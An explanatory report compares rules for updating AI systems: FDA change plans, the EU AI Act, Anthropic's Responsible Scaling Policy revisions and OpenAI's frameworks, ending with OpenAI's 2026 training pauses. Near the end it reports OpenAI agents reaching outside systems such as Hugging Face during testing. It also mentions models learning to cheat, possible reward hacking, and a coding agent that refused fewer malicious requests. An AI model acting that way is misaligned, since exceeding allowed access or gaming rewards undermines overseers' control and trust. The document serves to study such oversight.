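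The present rules partly address the objection. The FDA recognises data drift as a possible trigger for retraining, and a manufacturer with a plan can correct its model without waiting for another review. In its guidance, the agency also asks manufacturers how they will keep their data up to date and detect a fall in performance among particular groups of patients, and whether they have criteria for a rollback. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the agency issued separate draft guidance in 2025 that discusses monitoring for data drift.

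But much of this is advice. The FDA asks whether a manufacturer has a risk-based plan to monitor performance in real use and, if not, why it does not need one. An approved change plan allows a manufacturer to retrain a deteriorating model but does not generally oblige it to, because a manufacturer that never makes the planned changes has not departed from the plan. Most devices have no change plan. Their manufacturers must still report adverse events, but a gradual rise in missed diagnoses can be hard to recognise as an event.

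The FDA and Congress know about this gap. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance and patient safety after release.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

The developer of a chatbot could adopt several parts of this system. It could agree on tests before training an update, keep the test data away from the people who do the training, and compare each new version with the original as well as the latest. It could also commit to withholding any update that fails. Minimum scores like those in a change control plan would have defined when to withhold an update, which was missing from OpenAI's promises after the flattery episode.

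The list of permitted changes is much harder to transfer to general-purpose models. The wrist program has one job, so its manufacturer can say what a retrained version should do better and measure most of what matters with two numbers. An update to a general-purpose model can affect its coding, its medical advice and its readiness to refuse dangerous requests all at once. A list broad enough to cover all these effects would permit almost any change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that even for medical devices, a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

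The FDA has little experience with such systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of June 2026 it did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images. Some people have suggested that regulators should treat these systems more like health care providers than devices.

A developer could adapt this approach by listing limits instead of changes. Its plan could allow any update that keeps the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests above a set minimum and its skill at, say, writing malicious software below a stated level. The FDA's suggested boundaries for automatic updates follow similar reasoning. The developer wouldn't have to predict every improvement, but the limits, like any on specific behaviours, would miss dangers that nobody had named.

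Unexpected abilities would remain a problem. If the hypothetical hospital monitor learns to predict instability, its manufacturer needs a new review before selling the device for that purpose. A general-purpose chatbot has no such narrow purpose, so its users can try a new ability as soon as they receive the update, possibly before the developer knows the ability exists.

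## The European Union's rules on when a changed system must be assessed again

The FDA's change plans are optional and cover only medical devices. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers AI in many fields and requires companies to assess certain systems again after they change. It has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products, and for the general-purpose models inside many of them. Whether a high-risk system must be assessed again depends on whether a change affects its compliance or its purpose. The rules for a changed general-purpose model depend on who made the change, how much computing they used and what the developer thinks the change did to the risks.

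### When a high-risk system counts as new

The Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, or if it is used for one of the purposes listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Before selling the system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets those requirements for a stated purpose. Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently require an outside assessor, and providers assess the rest themselves.

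*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, sets out when a changed system must be assessed again. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment, but the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. A customer who makes such a modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

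Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles an American change plan, but for most Annex III uses no regulator approves the plan first. As CERRE points out, the changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

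Two further duties apply while the system is in use. Article 15 requires providers of learning systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operations. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, left Article 43(4) unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need one.

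In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that revising AI rules as evidence comes in is crucial to good regulation. The postponement is a weak example. Nobody had yet seen how the high-risk rules worked in practice, and lawmakers moved the dates mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late.

### A hiring system that learns from its own decisions

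Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants and retrains it every Sunday on the week's shortlists and hires. At release, the program shortlists women at 98 per cent of the rate for equally qualified men. In its initial assessment the company describes the weekly retraining and sets a floor of 90 per cent for this ratio. (The figures are invented, and the Act sets no such floor.)

Recruiters hire only from the shortlist, so a woman whom the program leaves off it can never become an example of a good hire. The next version therefore sees slightly fewer successful women. If each round of retraining lowers the ratio by a hundredth of its value, then after *n* weeks it is

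*ratio = 98 × 0.99ⁿ per cent*

The ratio is 90.4 per cent after eight weeks and 89.5 after nine. For the first eight weeks, the exemption in Article 43(4) applies and the company needs no new assessment. The ninth version falls outside the limits that the company set in advance. Releasing it would probably be a substantial modification, because it affects compliance with the requirements on bias. The company can keep using the eighth version, but the next retraining will also fail unless the company breaks the loop. It could shortlist some applicants whom the program ranked lower and learn from how recruiters judge them.

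As with an American change plan, the company needs to compare each version with the original as well as with the one before it, because each weekly fall is only about one point. It also needs to know which applicants are women. The 2026 amendment lets providers process more sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough, under strict safeguards.

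The law is less clear if the company wrote only that the program "retrains weekly on recent applications". CERRE treats a similar case as ambiguous, where routine retraining slightly shifts a hiring system's performance across demographic groups. It is also unsure whether reassessment is needed when a customer changes the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings, or when a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the product. The answer depends largely on how broadly the provider drew up its first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start, because the system has to comply across the whole range of planned changes, but fewer later changes require a new one.

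A change of purpose is usually easier to recognise. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer takes a system assessed for ranking outside applicants and uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeding it their performance reviews and adding analysis of video recordings. This is likely to be a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider. The original vendor would have to give the retailer documentation, access for testing and a list of known failures, unless the vendor had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

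The hiring program might be exempt from these rules if it goes on sale before December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to an older system only once its design changes significantly, or by August 2030 if it is intended for use by public authorities. The amendment doesn't define a significant change in design. If weekly retraining is not one, the ratio could fall far below 90 per cent without triggering these duties, though European discrimination law would still apply. The exemption also gives companies a reason not to change old designs, even those that need improvement.

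### Further training of a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no single purpose and does not undergo a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare an update with. The Act instead places duties on the model's provider. These are heaviest for models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one of them. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on when further training results in a new model and when it makes whoever did the training a provider.

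The original developer can train its model as much as it likes without creating a new one. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, anything the developer builds on the same large pretraining run (the first and usually biggest stage of training) is part of the same model's lifecycle. This includes fine-tuning after release. Several products with different names may therefore legally be one model.

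Another company that trains the model further becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when

*compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model*

The law firm Freshfields explains that if the company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the company instead uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. The company's duties as a provider cover only the modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

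Accounts differ on how firm the one-third threshold is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a case-by-case judgement in which the threshold creates a presumption. On that reading, a small but dangerous modification could still make the modifier a provider. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

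### What the Code of Practice adds

Since the original developer's model never becomes new through further training, the developer's duties after an update come mainly from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs the Code writes a model report for each model with systemic risk, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

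The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. After release, the developer monitors the model through sources such as user feedback and incident reports, and gives independent evaluators access to it.

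OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out the company's procedures for meeting these duties. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. The new framework covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts most capabilities into three tiers of danger. OpenAI treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

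| Occasion | What OpenAI says it will do |
|---|---|
| Release of an updated model, or reason to think its risks have changed | Possibly run lighter tests to see whether it needs new safeguards or a new report |
| Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk is materially weaker | Assess the risks again and update the report "as appropriate" |
| Every six months, for its most capable models | Decide whether to update the report |
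| Every 12 months | Review the framework itself |
| Material change to the framework | Publish the change and the reasons within 30 days |

OpenAI will not consider the six-monthly update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" under the Code's criteria. The first exception mentions only capabilities, while the Code's own wording also includes propensities. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users changed what the model tended to do more than what it could do, so a similar change might fall under this exception and not lead to a new report.

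The six-monthly check may also matter less because models are replaced so quickly. OpenAI releases a flagship model about every 51 days by Sullivan's count, so it will often have replaced a model, or be about to, by the time that model's six-month check is due. In those cases, most of the protection comes from the assessment before each release.

### A large new round of reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and now uses another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning to make it better at long programming tasks. This is a very large addition, half the computing used in the original training, but the model is legally still the same one. If the developer follows OpenAI's procedure, it runs lighter tests on the updated model. If these show that the model can now find security flaws it used to miss, the developer has grounds for a full risk assessment.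 If the remaining risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the update. Under the Code, it must also finish the new report before release.

If the lighter tests show nothing unusual, the developer may decide that the old justification still holds. It does not have to look further just because the training round was large, even though a long round of reinforcement learning gives a model many chances to learn reward hacking or other habits that nobody thought to test for.

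Now suppose that the developer had published the weights, and that other companies changed the model. All the figures are invented.

| Change | Who makes it | Added compute | Presumed new provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on programming | Original developer | 3 × 10²⁵ (a half) | No, always the same model |
| The same training | Another company | 3 × 10²⁵ (a half) | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on a smaller scale | Another company | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (a quarter) | No |
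| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | Another company | 6 × 10²¹ (a ten-thousandth) | No |
| A new memory and access to a bank account | Another company | None | No |

The company in the third row would be above the threshold if it could not estimate the original compute. The threshold would then be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the 2 × 10²⁵ that applies when the company knows the figure. A company using a very large model therefore faces a stricter rule if it doesn't know the original compute, though this also gives it a reason to find out.

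### Changes that the rules can miss

The amount of compute used in training is only loosely related to how much a model's behaviour changes. A company can use a lot of compute to make a model slightly better at mathematics, while a brief fine-tuning run can remove much of its caution. In the persona experiments, a small model learned to cheat with far less training than any legal threshold specifies.

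Measuring compute also doesn't detect changes that involve no training. The coding agent that learned from its own notes refused far fewer malicious requests, although its weights had not changed. The Code partly covers such cases, because new tools or new uses of a model can be grounds for updating the model's report. OpenAI's framework likewise covers integrations into the company's own systems that materially increase risk. But a developer may know little about the memories and tools that other companies add to its model.

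The definition of substantial modification suits these changes better because it applies to any change to a high-risk system, whatever caused it. CERRE lists new tools, revised system prompts and weaker filters as changes that could affect compliance. It also describes two situations in which the definition works badly.

The first is a hospital that connects several separately assessed systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it, within its agreed plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system's settings were validated with the old scores. If some patients now receive lower scores, their alarms will go off less readily, and the hospital may notice their decline later. The combination has become less safe even though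 nobody has substantially modified either system.

The other is an agent that a company gives to all its staff for general office work. If the agent starts to compare job candidates as one step in a larger task, it is doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. The law makes a company responsible when it changes a system's purpose, but here no company has decided to change anything. CERRE asks for further guidance on who should be responsible.

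### The case for thresholds that a regulator can check

Apart from the compute threshold, nearly all of these rules depend on the provider's judgement. The provider decides whether a change is "material", whether its grounds for concern are "reasonable" and, for most high-risk systems, whether the system initially complied. It has a commercial interest in the answers and may also be sincerely mistaken, as OpenAI was when it gave good trial results more weight than its testers' unease about GPT-4o.

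A numerical threshold reduces this problem. A regulator can check a training run against the company's computing records without relying on the company's opinion of the model, and good behaviour in tests does not lower the figure. The company also knows before training whether it will cross the threshold, which gives businesses their own reason to want one. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of companies preparing for the Act complains that the definition of substantial modification is vague and leaves them uncertain about their duties.

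The one-third rule also makes more sense as a way to divide responsibility than as a measure of danger. A small firm that adapts a model for legal research could not reasonably take over the duties of the company that built it. The original developer is already responsible for the model, so the Commission could instead require it to carry out a full assessment whenever further training exceeded, say, a tenth of the original compute, or whenever the model's refusal rate on fresh test questions fell by a set amount. The developer would still use its judgement about smaller changes, but it could no longer decide that a very large one needed only light testing.

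Developers can stop just below a fixed numerical threshold, and a figure that suits today's training methods may soon be out of date. CERRE accepts quantitative thresholds where they are feasible, but wants them, along with lists of changes that do and don't count, to support broader criteria. It also suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. This would catch the hiring program's slow decline even if its maker had compared each version only with the last, though it would add work for every provider.

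OpenAI's framework offers part of another solution. When the company accepts a model's risks, it records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so may no longer hold. These conditions could serve as triggers for a new assessment if OpenAI stated them as measurable values and gave them to the AI Office before release, because it would have chosen them before it had an update to defend. The framework does not commit OpenAI to being that precise.

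### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. By early October no fine or recall over a changed model had become public, so nobody knows how strictly the Commission will interpret terms such as "material". Two months is a short time for an investigation, so the absence of penalties is weak evidence of whether companies are complying.

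The European Parliament and Council also widened the AI Office's role in their July amendment. With some exceptions, the office alone now supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. It can demand access to a system, inspect a company's premises and order it to keep data. If a company obstructs an investigation, the daily penalty can reach 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. The office can also accept binding promises from a company and reopen the case if the facts materially change, which suits a product that its maker keeps retraining.

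The procedure may still be slow for such products. When a national authority suspects a violation, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release two more flagship models in that time, and the version that prompted the complaint might no longer be available to test.

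## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its revisions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy ties a model's safeguards to what the model can do, and Anthropic expected from the start to rewrite it as it learned more. A company can change its own rules as soon as its board agrees, while the AI Office may need months to act on a complaint. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's best-known promise, to pause development if its safeguards were not ready.

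### The policy of 2023

The first version covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. It set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be of real use to an attacker. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

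Each level required two kinds of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly security against theft of the model's weights, had to be ready before the company trained a model at that level, and deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used it. At level 3, for example, leading experts had to try and fail to get the model's help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic could not yet say what level 4 would require, so it promised to define that level before it first trained a level 3 model.

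The company designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model set off the warning, Anthropic would respond as follows:

1. If the next level's containment measures were ready, it would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they were not, it would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If the test had been too cautious, it would write a better one and amend the policy before resuming.
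4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
5. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for policies like its Responsible Scaling Policy and called the pledge to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of its own policy.

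### When to test again

A threshold only works if someone tests often enough to notice that a model has crossed it. Anthropic said it would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

Effective compute adjusts the amount of computing for improvements in method. A new model has four times the effective compute of an old one if the developer would have needed four times the computing to reach the same performance with the old methods. Roughly:

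*effective compute = operations used × gain in efficiency over the old methods*

Suppose the last model tested used 10²⁵ operations. A new model uses twice as many, with methods that are 1.5 times as efficient. Its effective compute has tripled, so no test is due. If the methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has quadrupled and the company must test, even though the number of operations has only doubled. The European thresholds are based on operations alone, so they would apply equally to both models. Effective compute is harder to measure, however, because the efficiency gain can't be calculated from the number of operations. Anthropic planned to infer the gain from the model's performance, but in 2024 it still called the method an open research question.

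In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI said it would test its most advanced models at every doubling of effective compute during training, a shorter interval than Anthropic's fourfold increase. If a run ends at ten times the effective compute of the last model tested, Anthropic's rule requires one test along the way, at four times, while OpenAI's requires three, at two, four and eight times.

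Anthropic's defence of the longer interval was its safety buffer. It aimed to set each warning at a level where a model would still need six times its effective compute to become dangerous. In the worst case, a model just escapes the warning at one test and has grown almost fourfold by the next. It can then still grow by a factor of

*buffer ÷ interval = 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5*

before it becomes dangerous. With a doubling interval the factor is 3. But suppose the true buffer is only 3. Under the fourfold rule, the model could then pass the dangerous level before anyone tested it again, while under the doubling rule it would still have a factor of 1.5 to go.

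The safe interval between tests therefore depends on how well the developer knows its buffer. After the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. This supports the shorter interval, and Anthropic had suggested in 2023 that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling. The argument for a longer interval is that a serious test of a half-trained model may require fine-tuning it first, and a hurried test can miss an ability.

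### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold trigger for testing but extended the three-month deadline to six months. The company explained that the shorter deadline had pushed its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. It had also missed the old deadline by three days. The explanation is plausible and the delay was trivial, although relaxing a deadline soon after missing it looks convenient.

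Extending the deadline from three months to six could let a model exceed the sixfold buffer between tests. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after pretraining were equivalent to a threefold increase in effective compute each year, or a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. If pretraining has also brought almost a fourfold increase since the last test, the total is about 5.3 under the old deadline, just inside the buffer, and about 6.9 under the new one, outside it. The 2024 version replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* raised another objection, that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. The post called for a promise to run the full assessment at least that often.

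The same revision made another part of the policy stricter. The first version required Anthropic to add safeguards when a model passed a particular test. Under the revision, Anthropic had to make a case that the model was far enough below each threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. This suits deep uncertainty, because not knowing leads to more protection. The rule had a practical effect in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards. Anthropic later explained that it had added safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

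### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause pledge

By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to judge whether its models had crossed another threshold, the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage even though the threshold had not been crossed. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one. The company also no longer promised to make the detailed case, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's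 RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI.

One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite was that tests had proved much less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

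The other reasons were political. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but the American government had moved slowly and was more interested in competitiveness. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had imagined for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND says its highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is not currently possible.

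These reasons stem from a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company therefore divided its policy into measures it plans to take whatever others do and more demanding ones it recommends to the whole industry. The first group includes its existing level 3 protections, and the second includes protecting model weights from theft by states, which the old policy would have required at a later stage.

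Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. The term roughly means a model that could replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
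- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

If a rival with weak safeguards is three months behind, neither promise applies, so Anthropic is free to continue or pause. This is also when it would face the most commercial pressure to continue.

### Risk reports and safety roadmaps

Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with two kinds of publication. Anthropic must issue a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The report covers the threats, test results and safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also list notable cases where the company departed from the practices described in the previous report.

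The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy must approve reports. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust is an outside body that Anthropic set up and consults on changes to the policy. An independent review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

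The policy no longer uses a fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger. Between reports, Anthropic must now publish an analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. This depends on the developer's own judgement, as do "material" changes under the European Code. The old trigger also involved judgement, because effective compute is an estimate, but it gave outsiders a number to ask about.

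The second publication, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress. By April 2026 it had met two of them by launching its planned projects on ambitious security research and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both were first steps, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

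Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the current one, again changed the definition of a highly capable model. Progress has doubled if one year brings as much as two years would have brought before, so if a normal year increases effective compute ninefold, a doubled year increases it 81-fold. Anthropic decided in July that the total pace of progress has to rise. If human researchers achieved less each year because they had used up the easy ideas, and AI tools made up the difference, progress would look steady. The model would then not count as highly capable unless it could replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic reasons that the trend would probably continue in such a case, while the threshold is meant to identify the start of a dramatic acceleration.

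### Learning or retreat

Anthropic calls the policy a living document and presents version 3.0 as the result of two and a half years' experience. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast".

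The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The old wording makes that reliance understandable. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling itself "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The warning Karnofsky mentions was in a footnote dating from October 2024. The 2023 version had allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, so someone who joined or supported the company that year because of the pledge had much less reason to expect its removal.

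Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later changed their minds. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a commitment the company would not follow. They also report the argument that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic will be assessing its own work.

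One way to tell whether Anthropic was learning or retreating is to ask whether it announced in advance what would make it loosen a rule. Its record is mixed. The 2024 footnote did name a condition, that another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic dropped the pledge without claiming that this had happened. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes one developer pausing while careless ones race ahead as a situation that "has not yet arisen". Changing the rule early is better than changing it on the day a model fails a test, but it also meant that nobody could check the company's reason against events.

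Approval by someone with no stake in the result would be stronger evidence. Anthropic's board approves each revision after consulting the trust, which has no veto over the policy. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. A third party also checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether the risks are acceptable. An American medical device maker, by contrast, usually needs a new FDA review to change its plan.

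A company that was only retreating would loosen its rules every time, and Anthropic has not done that.

| Version | Looser | Stricter | Reason given for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between tests, no fixed buffer, early signs of self-copying no longer trigger level 3 | Company must show that a model is below each threshold, new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Hurried tests were worse, and the science could not support a precise buffer |
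| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to states' weapons programmes | Abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | – | Theft by a few insiders adds little to the risks at this level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general pledge to pause, state-proof security only recommended | Risk Reports and roadmaps | One company cannot contain the risk alone |
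| 3.2, April 2026 | – | Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve reviewers | – |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff, see the unredacted reports | Company must disclose that it has cut something from a public report | Some details are too sensitive for a growing workforce |

Whether the policy has become stricter or looser depends on the type of rule. Since February 2026, the stricter changes have mostly concerned what Anthropic must publish and who may review it, while version 3.0 loosened the requirements for what Anthropic must have in place before it goes ahead. The timing of two changes also supports the critics. Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard in the same month that it first applied level 3 safeguards, and it replaced the threshold for AI research just as it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached that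 threshold.

The longer test interval fits the first reading well, because Anthropic had tried the shorter one and could explain what went wrong. The end of the pause pledge fits it less well. Anthropic had learned that governments were slow, tests were ambiguous and some safeguards were unattainable. This is evidence that the pledge would be hard to keep, not that a model past the old thresholds would be less dangerous than Anthropic had thought in 2023.

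### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a Critical model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-protected systems without human help.

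At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, because such a model could do great harm without being released, for instance if it were stolen or attacked other systems during a test. The 2025 text adds that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The following year, Anthropic gave up a similar written duty to halt development.

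OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 footnote set no such minimum. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has instead started with modest promises and added to them if its competitors are careful or far behind.

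The floor in OpenAI's clause prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it doesn't prevent a gradual decline in safeguards. Suppose three companies each block 99 per cent of attempts to misuse their models for cyberattacks, and two of them have adopted OpenAI's clause. Neither of those two can weaken its safeguards first, since each must stay above the company it is responding to. If the third drops to 90 per cent, the other two may drop to 91, if they judge the extra risk small compared with the risk the third has already created. If the third later drops to 80, they may follow again.

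## OpenAI's training pauses and safety cases in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI tightened its safeguards, mostly because its own models had misbehaved. It twice stopped reinforcement learning on its leading models and cancelled a planned model release. Its framework does allow it to relax its safeguards if a careless rival moves first.

### The pauses of July and August

OpenAI's first pause affected employees' use of a model more than training. The company had given some staff a model built for long tasks, which misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, a model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more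 control before restoring limited access.

Also in July, OpenAI agents reached systems outside the company during testing, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by pausing inference (running a model to produce outputs) for its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. Pausing inference can also halt reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring the answers it produces. OpenAI soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

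On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development at that level. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to attack its own research environments in search of weaknesses and to extend its monitoring. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it had also moved resources towards safety.

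The two weeks appear to have ended by the time of the announcement, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It wanted to train and test on a smaller scale first, to check its safeguards and gather more evidence about how the model would behave. Much of the work on Astra also had to wait until engineers moved it to more secure environments, and they moved safety research first.

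### The monitoring rules of August

Before the summer, OpenAI focused its monitoring on employees' use of its most advanced models and on its leading reinforcement learning runs. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The August rules cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, they cover all inference with tools, for any purpose.

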